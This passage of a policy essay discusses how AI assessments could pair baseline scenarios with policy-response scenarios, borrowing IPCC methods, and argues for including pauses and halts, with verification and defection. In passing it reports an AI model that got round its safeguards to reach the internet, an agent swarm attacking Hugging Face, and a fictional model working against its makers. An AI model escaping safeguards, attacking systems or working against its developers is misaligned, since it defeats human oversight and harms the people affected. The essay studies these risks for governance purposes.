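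This answers only part of the argument. Assessors can ask what would happen if governments passed a law without predicting whether they will, but they still have to guess how well the law would work. Whether they can replace that guess with a decent estimate depends on the evidence about each measure, and the answer is probably different for an incident-reporting law and a global treaty.

### Governments may agree on the technology

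Governments disagree a good deal about regulating AI. GO-Science says American policy has moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" approach, while the European Union has passed a broad AI law. Two governments with different policies could still accept an assessment's finding that AI systems can now complete software projects of a certain length, or that nobody knows whether this progress will continue. They could then argue about policy without first arguing about the facts. If the assessment also compared licensing with voluntary commitments, one of them might reject the whole document.

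Published work supports only the first half of this argument, that consensus among researchers and decision-makers is useful. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a useful consensus "could be as simple as agreeing on what we don't know", and without it, fear of doing too little or too much limits what decision-makers can do. The article does not claim that adding policy responses would destroy such a consensus.

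An OECD survey on risk thresholds gives some tentative support for leaving policy responses out, though its participants were mostly experts rather than governments. The survey had 166 participants from the organisation's network of AI experts, and another 45 people contributed to a public consultation. In the preliminary results, participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that outsiders should be able to verify them, but disagreed about what should happen when a threshold is breached.

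But descriptions of the technology also cause disputes. The same survey found a lack of reliable methods for estimating risks and assessing what models can do. At the June 2024 meeting, the OECD group's members disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a coherent concept, whether anyone will build it and how. Ireland objected to the tone of a description in the interim Safety Report, not to a policy. Discussing how capabilities will develop also quickly raises the subjects of jobs and economic power, which are among those that, according to the article on the OECD's site, are likely to complicate international discussion.

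So the reply depends on whether governments accept an assessment more readily when it leaves policy responses out. There is little evidence on this for AI, because the UN panel has yet to publish its first comprehensive report. Agreement also may not mean much, since every government might accept a statement that AI could stall or accelerate because the statement commits none of them to anything.

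### Reporting only the present evidence

A stricter view is that an assessment should report what the evidence shows now and avoid scenarios altogether. This view is also a reconstruction. The nearest published support comes from two participants in the June 2024 meeting, neither of whom asked the OECD group to give up scenarios. One wanted the group to examine the evidence for each future risk and prioritise the risks that were best supported and would matter most, "instead of jumping to a focus on AGI". The other thought that big technology companies often drive discussion of AGI to help secure funding.

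Still, leaving scenarios out has advantages. Reviewers can check a claim about present evidence against the studies behind it, but they can't check a scenario about 2030 that way. Scenarios also become misleading as they go out of date, as the OECD's stalled trajectory had by the month it was published. A measurement from the same period is also old by now, but it is dated and isn't presented as a lower limit. A report without scenarios also doesn't need to assume anything about what governments will do, so it avoids the criticism that its capability trajectories contain a hidden assumption about policy.

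Describing only today's systems hurts readers who have to decide in advance. If the ministry's incident-reporting law takes three years to draft, pass and bring into force, it will apply to the AI systems of late 2029. If the UN panel's range of doubling times held for those three years, the software tasks AI could complete would become 35 to about 500 times as long. A ministry that knew only about today's systems might write a law that relies on people noticing failures, and then have to apply it to systems that work for months without review.

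The ministry has to make some assumption about the future. Without scenarios from an independent body, it has to build its own, use the forecasts of the companies it wants to regulate, or assume that 2029 will look like 2026. The last option is the OECD's stalled trajectory, adopted without considering the arguments against it. Several members at the June 2024 meeting wanted the group to consider how governments could prepare if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, and a report limited to present evidence would give those governments very little help. Such a report would be more useful to a regulator that could rewrite its rules within weeks, because that regulator could wait for each new measurement and respond to it.

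## The case for response scenarios beside a baseline

A ministry drafting a law for 2029 needs to know what AI systems will be able to do by then and what its law would change. An assessment can help with both if it keeps a baseline, in which governments adopt no new policy, and adds scenarios that differ from the baseline only in a stated response. Because they all start from the same economy, companies and technology, any difference between the outcomes comes from the response, to the extent that the assessors' assumptions are right.

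The two scenarios should have the same starting assumptions except for the response, but their results may differ in many ways. A testing law could raise developers' costs, delay releases and lead some companies to move abroad, and the assessors have to include those effects even where they are unwelcome. But they can't also give the scenario with the law a stronger economy or more cautious companies. The British scenarios differ in too many other ways for this kind of comparison, and the other three assessments don't attempt one. Most of the case for response scenarios therefore comes from climate research, and the AI version below is an illustration.

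### Mapping routes without choosing one

As co-chair of the IPCC's Working Group III, which assesses ways to limit climate change, the German economist Ottmar Edenhofer had to defend the description of policies. When governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the group's summary, they cut the parts they could not agree on. That summer, Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who headed the group's technical support unit, published a commentary on the episode in *Science*. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), they called for a clear division of roles, with scientists as mapmakers who work out pathways to several climate goals and policymakers as navigators who choose the route.

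An assessment can compare policy responses without recommending one. Suppose, as an invented example, that it finds mandatory testing would delay each new AI model by three months and stop most dangerous releases, while a voluntary scheme would delay models by two weeks and stop few. A government that puts safety first and one that puts growth first can accept the same findings and pick different schemes. To recommend one, the assessors would have to decide how much delay is acceptable to prevent a dangerous release, which is a value judgement they can leave to governments.

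*Cartography of policy paths* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) gave the argument a philosophical basis. Many assessments rely on a division of labour in which politicians set the goal and experts find the means. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think this fails because the means have side effects, and people may want a different goal once they know about them. In their example, governments use carbon taxes and renewable energy subsidies to try to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. These policies lead to heavy use of bioenergy, which could raise food prices and release more greenhouse gases as land use changes. Governments might then add food security to their goals, or even reconsider the 2°C limit.

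AI policy could have similar unintended effects. A government that wants to keep dangerous models from the public might require a licence for every large training run. If the cost of a licence drives out smaller developers, a few companies will control the best systems, which the government may dislike just as much. A response scenario can reveal this risk before the law passes.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch also have a political reason for showing several pathways. A politician can more easily claim that there is no alternative when experts have backed a single pathway than when they have published three workable ones.

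Assessors can't map every route, though, and their selection can be biased. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's claim that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They propose that policymakers and other affected groups help select the routes, and that the selection cover the objectives and political outlooks that people dispute. They also want assessors to study what a policy did after it has taken effect and correct the map. An annual AI assessment could do this more often than the IPCC, whose reports come years apart.

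Working Group III faced a dispute even though it treated its work as map-making. Edenhofer told the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that the group had tried to be explicit about its assumptions and that this approach came under attack in Berlin. The map-making argument explains why an assessment can describe policies without prescribing one, but governments may not accept it.

### How climate researchers keep policy separate

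Climate researchers can compare policies because they describe policies separately from the rest of a scenario. Their scenarios currently combine an account of how society develops, a level of climate change, and a set of policy assumptions that connects the two.

The account of society comes from five shared socioeconomic pathways. Each combines a storyline with figures such as population and economic growth. The five storylines describe a sustainable world, a middle course, regional rivalry, inequality, and development based on fossil fuels. The pathways can include policies on schools, health or energy supply, but by design they exclude climate policy and damage from climate change.

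The level of climate change is expressed as radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. The original four levels for 2100 range from 2.6, which is compatible with the 2°C goal, to 8.5. According to *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, one aim of separating these levels from the socioeconomic pathways was to let climate modellers and researchers who study society work in parallel. Climate modellers could start from the forcing levels without waiting for the pathways, which took until 2016.

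A modelling team first picks a socioeconomic pathway and calculates emissions without climate policy, which gives a reference scenario. It then picks a forcing level and adds policy to the model, usually a carbon price, until emissions are low enough to meet that level. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, instructs these teams in its *SSP Study Protocol* to run each pathway once as a reference and up to four times with a target, at 6.0, 4.5, 3.4 or 2.6 watts. For example, "SSP1-60" is the sustainable pathway held to 6 watts. Comparing it with "SSP1-ref" shows what the policy changed, because both runs start from the same assumptions about society.

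*A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research* (Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues, 2014) describes the resulting grid as a guide for writing new scenarios and a way to classify existing ones. Classification would suit the UN panel because it does no new research. The panel could sort existing AI scenarios into a grid and point out the empty cells.

#### Shared policy assumptions

A forcing level specifies an outcome but not the policies that lead to it. All countries could adopt the same carbon price at once, or a few could start and the rest join decades later. The framework's designers therefore added shared climate policy assumptions, packages that research teams can use so that their results are comparable. A package can contain goals, such as an emissions target, and measures, such as a carbon tax or a fund to help poor countries adapt. It can also contain obstacles, such as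 a group of countries that stays outside an agreement until a certain date.

To compare packages at the same forcing level, a team leaves out the global emissions goal, because the forcing level already sets it. The team then holds the pathway and the target fixed and changes only how countries cooperate. The cost of meeting the target depends on the package, and some targets cannot be met if countries act separately.

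Some policies could belong either to the pathway or to the package, and the designers sort them by motive. If a country would require a certain share of renewable electricity anyway to reduce its dependence on imported fuel, the requirement is part of the pathway. If the country then tightens the requirement to cut emissions, only the tightening goes into the package. Many policies have mixed motives, so researchers have to decide some cases individually. Climate policies already in force, such as the European Union's carbon price, can go into a minimal package of existing policy, because a reference scenario without them would be wrong about the present.

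Some combinations of pathway and response don't work. A pathway of regional rivalry is incompatible with a global carbon market, and modellers could find no way to bring that pathway down to 2.6 watts per square metre. This result is useful because it suggests that a world of hostile blocs couldn't meet the strictest climate goals, whatever individual governments did.

The climate design also took a long time to develop. The IPCC produced its own scenarios until 2000, then in 2006 handed the work to outside researchers and limited itself to facilitating it. According to *Scenarios*, they developed the forcing levels between 2005 and 2010 and the socioeconomic pathways between 2010 and 2016. A panel that reports on AI every year can't wait a decade, so it would have to start with a smaller, rougher design.

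### A matrix for AI

Assessors could start with a grid that has the OECD's four trajectories as rows and three packages of responses as columns. The first package, present policy, contains the laws and company commitments in force on a stated date. The second, stronger safety requirements, adds independent tests before release, incident reporting and better protection against model theft, but does not limit how capable a model may be. In the third, coordinated restraint, the leading AI countries agree to cap the size of training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check compliance.

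The trajectories in the rows should first be redefined slightly to describe how fast AI would advance under present policy. The OECD's trajectories describe what AI can do by 2030 whatever the cause. Under that definition, "progress accelerates under coordinated restraint" is close to a contradiction, because the cap exists to prevent acceleration. With the new definition, assessors can report how much a response would change the pace of progress.

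Under that definition, two of the 12 cells don't make sense. If progress stalls by itself, governments have little reason to negotiate a treaty to slow it, and a cap on larger training runs would change almost nothing. The same is mostly true if progress slows, although a very low cap would still have an effect, and a serious accident might frighten governments into adopting one.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method to build its AI scenarios. It began with nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations. The factors include whether AI systems can greatly speed up AI research and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement that restricts the development of powerful models. The team discarded pairs and triplets of factors that clashed or seemed irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an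 escalating US–China AI race in a world where AI can't speed up AI research, reasoning that neither government would then treat AI as a national security priority. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines.

Removing the two inconsistent cells from the AI grid leaves ten, which is still too many for a summary that ministers will read. The table shows one way to cut them to five.

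| Trajectory under present policy | Present policy | Stronger safety requirements | Coordinated restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Drop, since AI has already passed this level on software tasks | Drop, for the same reason | Inconsistent |
| Progress slows | Keep, as the low baseline | Drop, since people still review important decisions | Inconsistent in most versions |
| Progress continues | Keep, as the main baseline | Keep | Keep |
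| Progress accelerates | Keep, as the high baseline | Add first if there is room | Add if governments could agree in time |

The row for continued progress is complete because readers can isolate the effect of a response only by comparing scenarios that share a trajectory. The other two baselines are there to keep readers from mistaking the middle one for a forecast. This happened with the IPCC's six 1992 scenarios, none of which included new climate policy. Users were supposed to work with the full range, but *Scenarios* reports that they often took a single high-emission scenario as the baseline.

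The high baseline is rather implausible, because governments would be unlikely to keep their 2026 policies for years if AI could outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The baseline is still useful for comparison, and climate researchers also use idealised cases that don't fully match reality. A more serious problem is that stopping at five scenarios leaves the accelerating trajectory without a response scenario, although governments facing it would have the most to lose from choosing badly. The first scenario to add should therefore be one with stronger safety requirements on that trajectory.

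The comparison also requires assessors to report the same outcomes in every cell, such as the time horizon of the best systems, the delay between training and release, the number of serious incidents, and who can use the leading models. Under continued progress, stronger safety requirements might leave the time horizon almost unchanged, add some delay and prevent some incidents. Restraint would shorten the horizon for a while, and the assessors would have to describe what happens once the cap ends. Nobody has a reliable estimate yet of the effect of most AI measures, so many entries would be wide ranges or just a direction of change.

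The climate rule about motives also applies to AI. Privacy laws that governments would pass anyway belong in every scenario. American controls on chip exports are harder to classify. They are part of the background insofar as they are meant to keep the US ahead of China, but if the US tightened them to enforce a cap on training runs, the tightening would be part of the restraint package.

### Two slowdowns with the same capability

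A hypothetical calculation illustrates why a response scenario needs more than a lower capability score. Suppose the best AI systems have a time horizon of 16 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. After 24 months, it will have doubled six times, to 1,024 hours.

If progress slows for technical reasons and each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, as in the OECD's rule for slow progress, the first four doublings take 4, 5.2, 6.8 and 8.8 months. Three are complete after about 16 months, and the fourth is about nine-tenths complete by month 24, which gives a horizon of about 241 hours.

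In another version, the technology doesn't slow down, but governments agree on a pause from month 8 to month 16. Growth continues for 16 of the 24 months, which is enough for four doublings, and the horizon reaches 256 hours.

| Months from the start | No slowdown | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Eight-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 128 hours | 85 hours | 64 hours |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 241 hours | 256 hours |
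| 36 | 8,192 hours | 507 hours | 2,048 hours |

At month 24, the slowing and paused paths differ by only 6%, far too little to measure reliably. On both, AI systems can complete projects that take a person about six weeks. A year later, the horizons differ fourfold. AI systems can complete projects that take a person about three months on the slowing path and about a full working year on the paused path, because the four-month doublings resumed when the pause ended.

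An assessment that described both worlds only by their capability at month 24 would put them in the same scenario. A ministry reading it could not tell whether the horizon would double again in four months or in most of a year. Several measurements over time would help, since the horizon quadruples between months 16 and 24 on the paused path but doesn't quite double on the slowing path. But from measurements alone, the ministry couldn't tell why progress slowed or whether a government could make the slowdown last longer.

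The Centre for Future Generations does record causes in its scenarios, which project the computing power of the largest training run each year. In Plateau, growth slows because of diminishing returns and a lack of investment. In Big AI, progress slows around 2027 because of regulatory uncertainty, and in Diplomacy a major AI incident in 2028 sharply slows the growth of training runs. These storylines also differ in many other respects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a response. Plateau has two endings, but they split over whether one company's huge training run succeeds. The same structure would isolate the effect of a policy if the endings split over whether governments adopt a law.

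#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes a complete pause, but a real one would probably be partial. If governments stopped large training runs, researchers could still find better algorithms, and chipmakers could still improve their hardware. If these advances continued at half the normal pace, the eight months would include one doubling instead of none. The horizon would then reach 512 hours at month 24 and 4,096 at month 36, twice the figures in the table.

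Developers might also catch up after the pause. If they kept buying chips during it and used them all when it ended, they could return to the original path and reach 8,192 hours by month 36. The pause would then have caused only a temporary delay. Governments might still want that delay if they used those months to improve safeguards, but capability at the end of the chart would be the same as without a pause. A long pause could instead scare off investors and slow later growth.

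The starting numbers are uncertain as well, since 16 hours is METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview and four months is the fast end of the UN panel's range. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would reach about 170 hours after 24 months without a slowdown, instead of 1,024. The comparison doesn't depend on the exact figures, though, because growth that resumes at its old rate will eventually overtake growth that keeps slowing.

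### Whether the choice of packages is arbitrary

A critic could still object that response packages require many arbitrary choices. The package for coordinated restraint needs a start date, a list of countries, a cap and a level of compliance. With three options for each, there are 81 versions of the package. The assessors publish one, and readers cannot tell whether another would have looked much better or worse.

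Assessors can choose packages less arbitrarily by deriving them from a few stated dimensions. *Shared Policy Assumptions (SPAs)*, from the Swiss federal research institute WSL, does this for Swiss climate policy. It has one package for the policies in force in 2024 and four that combine different levels of climate ambition and state intervention. "Green State" and "Ecological Republic" both have ambitious targets, but the state intervenes strongly in the first and relies more on voluntary action in the second. The names could be more neutral, but a reader can see how the packages differ and which combinations of the two dimensions they cover.

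For AI, the dimensions might be whether a response limits development or only sets conditions for release, and whether countries act together or alone. These give four combinations: shared safety rules, national safety rules, coordinated restraint and restraint by a single country. Stating the dimensions makes it obvious that the matrix above has no package for the last of these, in which a country slows its own developers while its rivals continue. A government considering that step would want to see it included.

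Assessors can also be open about their choice of timing. One Earth's *Six framing pathways for future earth system models* describes a proposal to organise climate scenarios into six types. One assumes no further climate action, and another assumes delayed action, roughly in line with countries' current pledges, that stabilises the climate but misses the target. An AI assessment could likewise model the same safety requirements in two scenarios, with the second starting two years later. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would be 64 times as long by the later start, so the assessors would have to ask whether tests designed for the earlier systems would still work. Governments waiting for better evidence would probably learn more from that comparison than from another package of measures.

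The selection of scenarios can still be biased. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely downloadable and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It did not consider these futures unlikely. Both reasons for leaving them out are sensible, and the team states them openly, but a minister who reads only the finished scenarios will see a bleaker picture of open models than the analysis supports.

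Climate scenarios have had a similar problem for years. Many of those that meet the 2°C or 1.5°C goal depend heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air, particularly by growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon underground. Nobody does this at the necessary scale. According to *Scenarios*, this approach appears so constantly in the models' results that it has come to seem inescapable, at the expense of options that modellers include less often. The models represent new technology better than changes in how people live, and they rarely include futures without economic growth. A set of scenarios can therefore make one option look like the only one, even though the modellers recommend nothing.

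This objection is stronger for AI than for climate. A climate model at least calculates the consequences of a package from stated equations, which other researchers can inspect if the team publishes them. For AI, the assessors would rely mostly on judgement both to choose the package and to estimate its effects. Involving governments, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend, would help make the selection relevant but would also let them remove scenarios they find embarrassing.

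The assessors could limit that risk by publishing the whole grid, with a reason for each cell they dropped and the name of any government that asked for a change. They could also give the assumptions for each package in enough detail for a ministry to replace them with its own. The ministry could then change only the start date or the cap and keep the rest of the scenario.

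## The case for including deliberate restraint

Assessors would be more tempted to drop coordinated restraint than either of the other two columns in the AI matrix, because several governments would object to including it. Supporters of the third position want to keep it, mainly because it might prevent some irreversible harms.

Restraint covers different measures. A slowdown lowers the rate of progress, a pause stops progress for a set time, a capability limit allows work only below a certain level, and a halt stops progress until some condition is met.

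### Irreversible harm

Governments can usually let a new technology spread and fix problems as they appear, which works when people can repair the harm. It wouldn't work for loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. By contrast, governments can usually reverse a decision to wait, so waiting has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open.

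The case for delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose, for illustration, that going ahead now carries a 5% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and that a year's delay, spent on safety research, would cut it to 4%. The delay is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as losing a year of AI's benefits. Somebody who thinks human extinction is possible will easily accept that premise. But if the research achieved nothing, the world would lose a year of benefits and still face a 5% chance of catastrophe.

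Waiting can do irreversible harm too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people would die because of a long pause. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to include the option of not proceeding in the comparison, but it doesn't settle which option is better.

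### Working back from an outcome

A target-seeking scenario could start from an outcome such as keeping AI under human control until 2040, much as climate researchers build pathways from temperature goals. Suppose that under present policy AI will reach a level nobody can control in 36 months, but safety methods that can control it will take 60. Governments would then have to keep AI below that level for an extra 24 months. If a treaty takes 12 months to negotiate and its inspection system another 18 to build, negotiations would have to start within six months. If AI will instead reach that level in only 24 months, the treaty would come too late, and only faster measures by companies or individual governments could help.

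The calculation assumes that safety research continues at full speed while AI is held back, and whether it can depends on when the pause comes. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believes that current models can, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

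Governments may soon agree on a target that the UN panel could use. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Its core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham proposes four guardrails, covering control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, none of which would halt AI development.

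If the G20 adopted the principle, the panel could ask which measures would achieve it. Better testing might be enough, but according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the UK AI Security Institute found no reliable evidence that current methods will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A panel that had ruled out restraint in advance couldn't say whether the principle was achievable without it.

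### Scenarios that already include restraint

The most thorough restraint scenario is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley. It describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and favours an internationally coordinated halt. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's forecast, has two endings, one of them a slowdown. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with authority to pause development.

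In March 2025, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, also held an exercise of this kind, a workshop with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios*, though participants may not all share their conclusions.

| Work | What stops or slows | Who acts | How they check | How it ends |
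|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt (Barnett and Scher) | Frontier AI development and deployment worldwide | Governments, by international agreement | Monitoring of specialised chips and computing power | When researchers can justify resuming, possibly after decades |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The leading American company's best model | A committee of executives and officials | Researchers read the reasoning of more transparent models | Progress resumes within months, using safer models |
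| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Large training projects with unacceptable risks | A network of national AI safety institutes | Audits of models, security and company governance | Presumably when the institutes accept the risks |
| CIGI's recommendation (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | Human-level AI and superintelligence, by any developer | Governments, above all those with leading AI companies | Authorisation before anyone builds a system above set thresholds | When a legitimate process judges the risk tolerable |

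Barnett and Scher distinguish the halt from the ability to halt, which they call an Off Switch and which consists of the laws, institutions and technical tools for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They accept that there was too little political will for a halt in 2025, so they mainly ask governments to build the Off Switch and keep the option open. A government that doubts the danger could still want an Off Switch, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

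They also rate four dangers under each of their four scenarios. They rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under the halt, and the first two as high under continued light regulation. These ratings are the judgement of people who want a halt. Their chart of how one scenario might lead to another assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step. An international assessment would need to add scenarios in which things go wrong, such as a halt that one country secretly abandons in its third year.

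In *AI 2027*, a committee at an AI company learns that the company's best model may be working against its makers. In one ending the committee carries on, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other it takes the model out of use, returns to an older one and trains more transparent successors. Everything before the decision is the same, so the story comes closer to isolating the effect of a response than most AI scenarios do. But the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, had to assume that the new safety methods work.

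The conditional treaty depends on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which training needs strict oversight. Developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's arithmetic steps. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may develop models, and a few add another above which nobody may develop them.

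A fixed threshold would also weaken over time. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, as Hobbs and colleagues report for 2012 to 2023, developers could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation after two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for it to cover models of the same capability. Under one proposal in the review, they would meet about it at least once a year, and under another, they would revise it every couple of months.

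Ending a pause may be harder than starting it. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK institute's warning that tests can't yet certify a system as safe, and they found disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and suggests a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A pause might never begin if governments have to prove danger, but it could last for years if developers have to prove safety, because no test is good enough.

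Restraint plays a smaller part in the CIGI report, appearing among the policy recommendations. The five main scenarios differ in how capable and controllable AI is and how many developers lead the field. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recognise that policy, as well as technical bottlenecks, could cause a plateau. Unless policy has "imposed and assured" the plateau, they treat it much like continued fast progress, because a breakthrough could end it at any time. Even an assured plateau lasts only as long as the policy, as the earlier calculation of an eight-month pause illustrated.

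### The pauses of 2026

The leading developers' actions in 2026 provide some evidence on whether restraint is realistic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic (2026) had announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

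Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and might extend the delay if security was still inadequate in January. Smaller research projects continued.

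Six weeks is a short time, even at the current pace of AI. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for six weeks would make the horizon on any later date about a fifth shorter. The real effect is probably smaller because Anthropic's other research continued.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei presents this as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off, so the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

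In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI would set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such a limit would be easier to include in a scenario than a general promise of caution, provided that perplexity tracks the abilities people worry about.

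Some of this restraint has commercial explanations. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paid use, so slower development could improve profits. Anthropic had also listed its shares 11 days before announcing the delay. OpenAI, however, describes its September pause as having a "real competitive cost". Motives can be mixed, but they matter for a scenario because a company that slows down to save money may speed up again when investors want growth.

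#### Calls for coordination

In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, except that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The phrase "pacing the frontier" was already in use, and Amodei's September essay linked to the letter of that name.

Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with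 China. A hotline would impose no limits, but it would give the two governments a channel that a later agreement could use.

There is also evidence against expecting restraint. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had in February dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* that President Trump had promised never to stifle AI. The British plan faces similar resistance. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) judges that Burnham needs both the US and China on board. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising reporting by Politico, says that the American administration resists international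 regulation and that few people know what form the compact would take.

The 2026 cases make a short pause by one company a realistic scenario. They are much weaker evidence for an international halt, because the companies chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume. No government forced a developer to pause, and no rival committed to stopping at the same time. OpenAI acknowledges that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

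### Whether restraint is possible and whether it is desirable

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two claims need different evidence. A successful treaty would show that countries can stop, but the pause might still do more harm than good. A halt might also be best for everyone but infeasible because no government trusts the others.

Häggström and Amodei disagree mostly about desirability. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. Amodei thinks careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *Being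 Against Handoverism*, thezvi writes that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows that avoids handing control to AI without being at least as bad as doing so.

An assessment that includes a halt can describe what each side expects to happen under it and which evidence would change the answer, though it can't settle that dispute. For example, the case for stopping would weaken if researchers learned to detect hidden aims reliably, and strengthen if tests kept failing on more capable models.

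#### Defection

The usual objection to restraint is that whoever slows down first will lose. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A complete six-week stop would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research would use up all of it if China kept its present pace.

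This is a serious objection to restraint by one country, and it is also why Amodei wants both coordination with China and continued export controls. Assessors could address it by including defection in the scenario, describing a pause that China joins, one that it refuses, and one that it joins and then breaks. A government could then see how much of the benefit depends on Chinese cooperation, instead of having to accept or reject restraint as a whole.

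Countries might also restrain each other without trust. In Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario, the US and China slow AI development by threatening to damage any project that seems likely to give the other a decisive advantage. Each side must be able to see what the other is building and disrupt it in time. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high, so this restraint could avoid an AI catastrophe but make war more likely.

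#### Verification

Computing power is easiest to check, because training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips and few companies can supply them. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work inside a company, as supervisors do in some banks, with employee-like access to its systems and training processes. They would check what can't be learned from its chips. Neither method is much use against an undeclared project that needs only a small data centre.

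According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei himself warns that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with secret non-compliance. Barnett and Scher list how to monitor computing power during a halt among their open research questions. So the treaty scenarios assume an inspection system that doesn't fully exist.

Assessors can make that assumption explicit. Suppose a secret project's time horizon doubles every four months. If inspectors took six months to discover the project, its horizon could nearly triple before they found it. If they took two years, it could grow 64-fold, and other countries would have much less reason to stay in the agreement. These figures are pessimistic, because a hidden project would probably have fewer chips and researchers than an open one. The scenario therefore needs a range of detection times, including some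 that cause the halt to fail.

#### Forgone benefits

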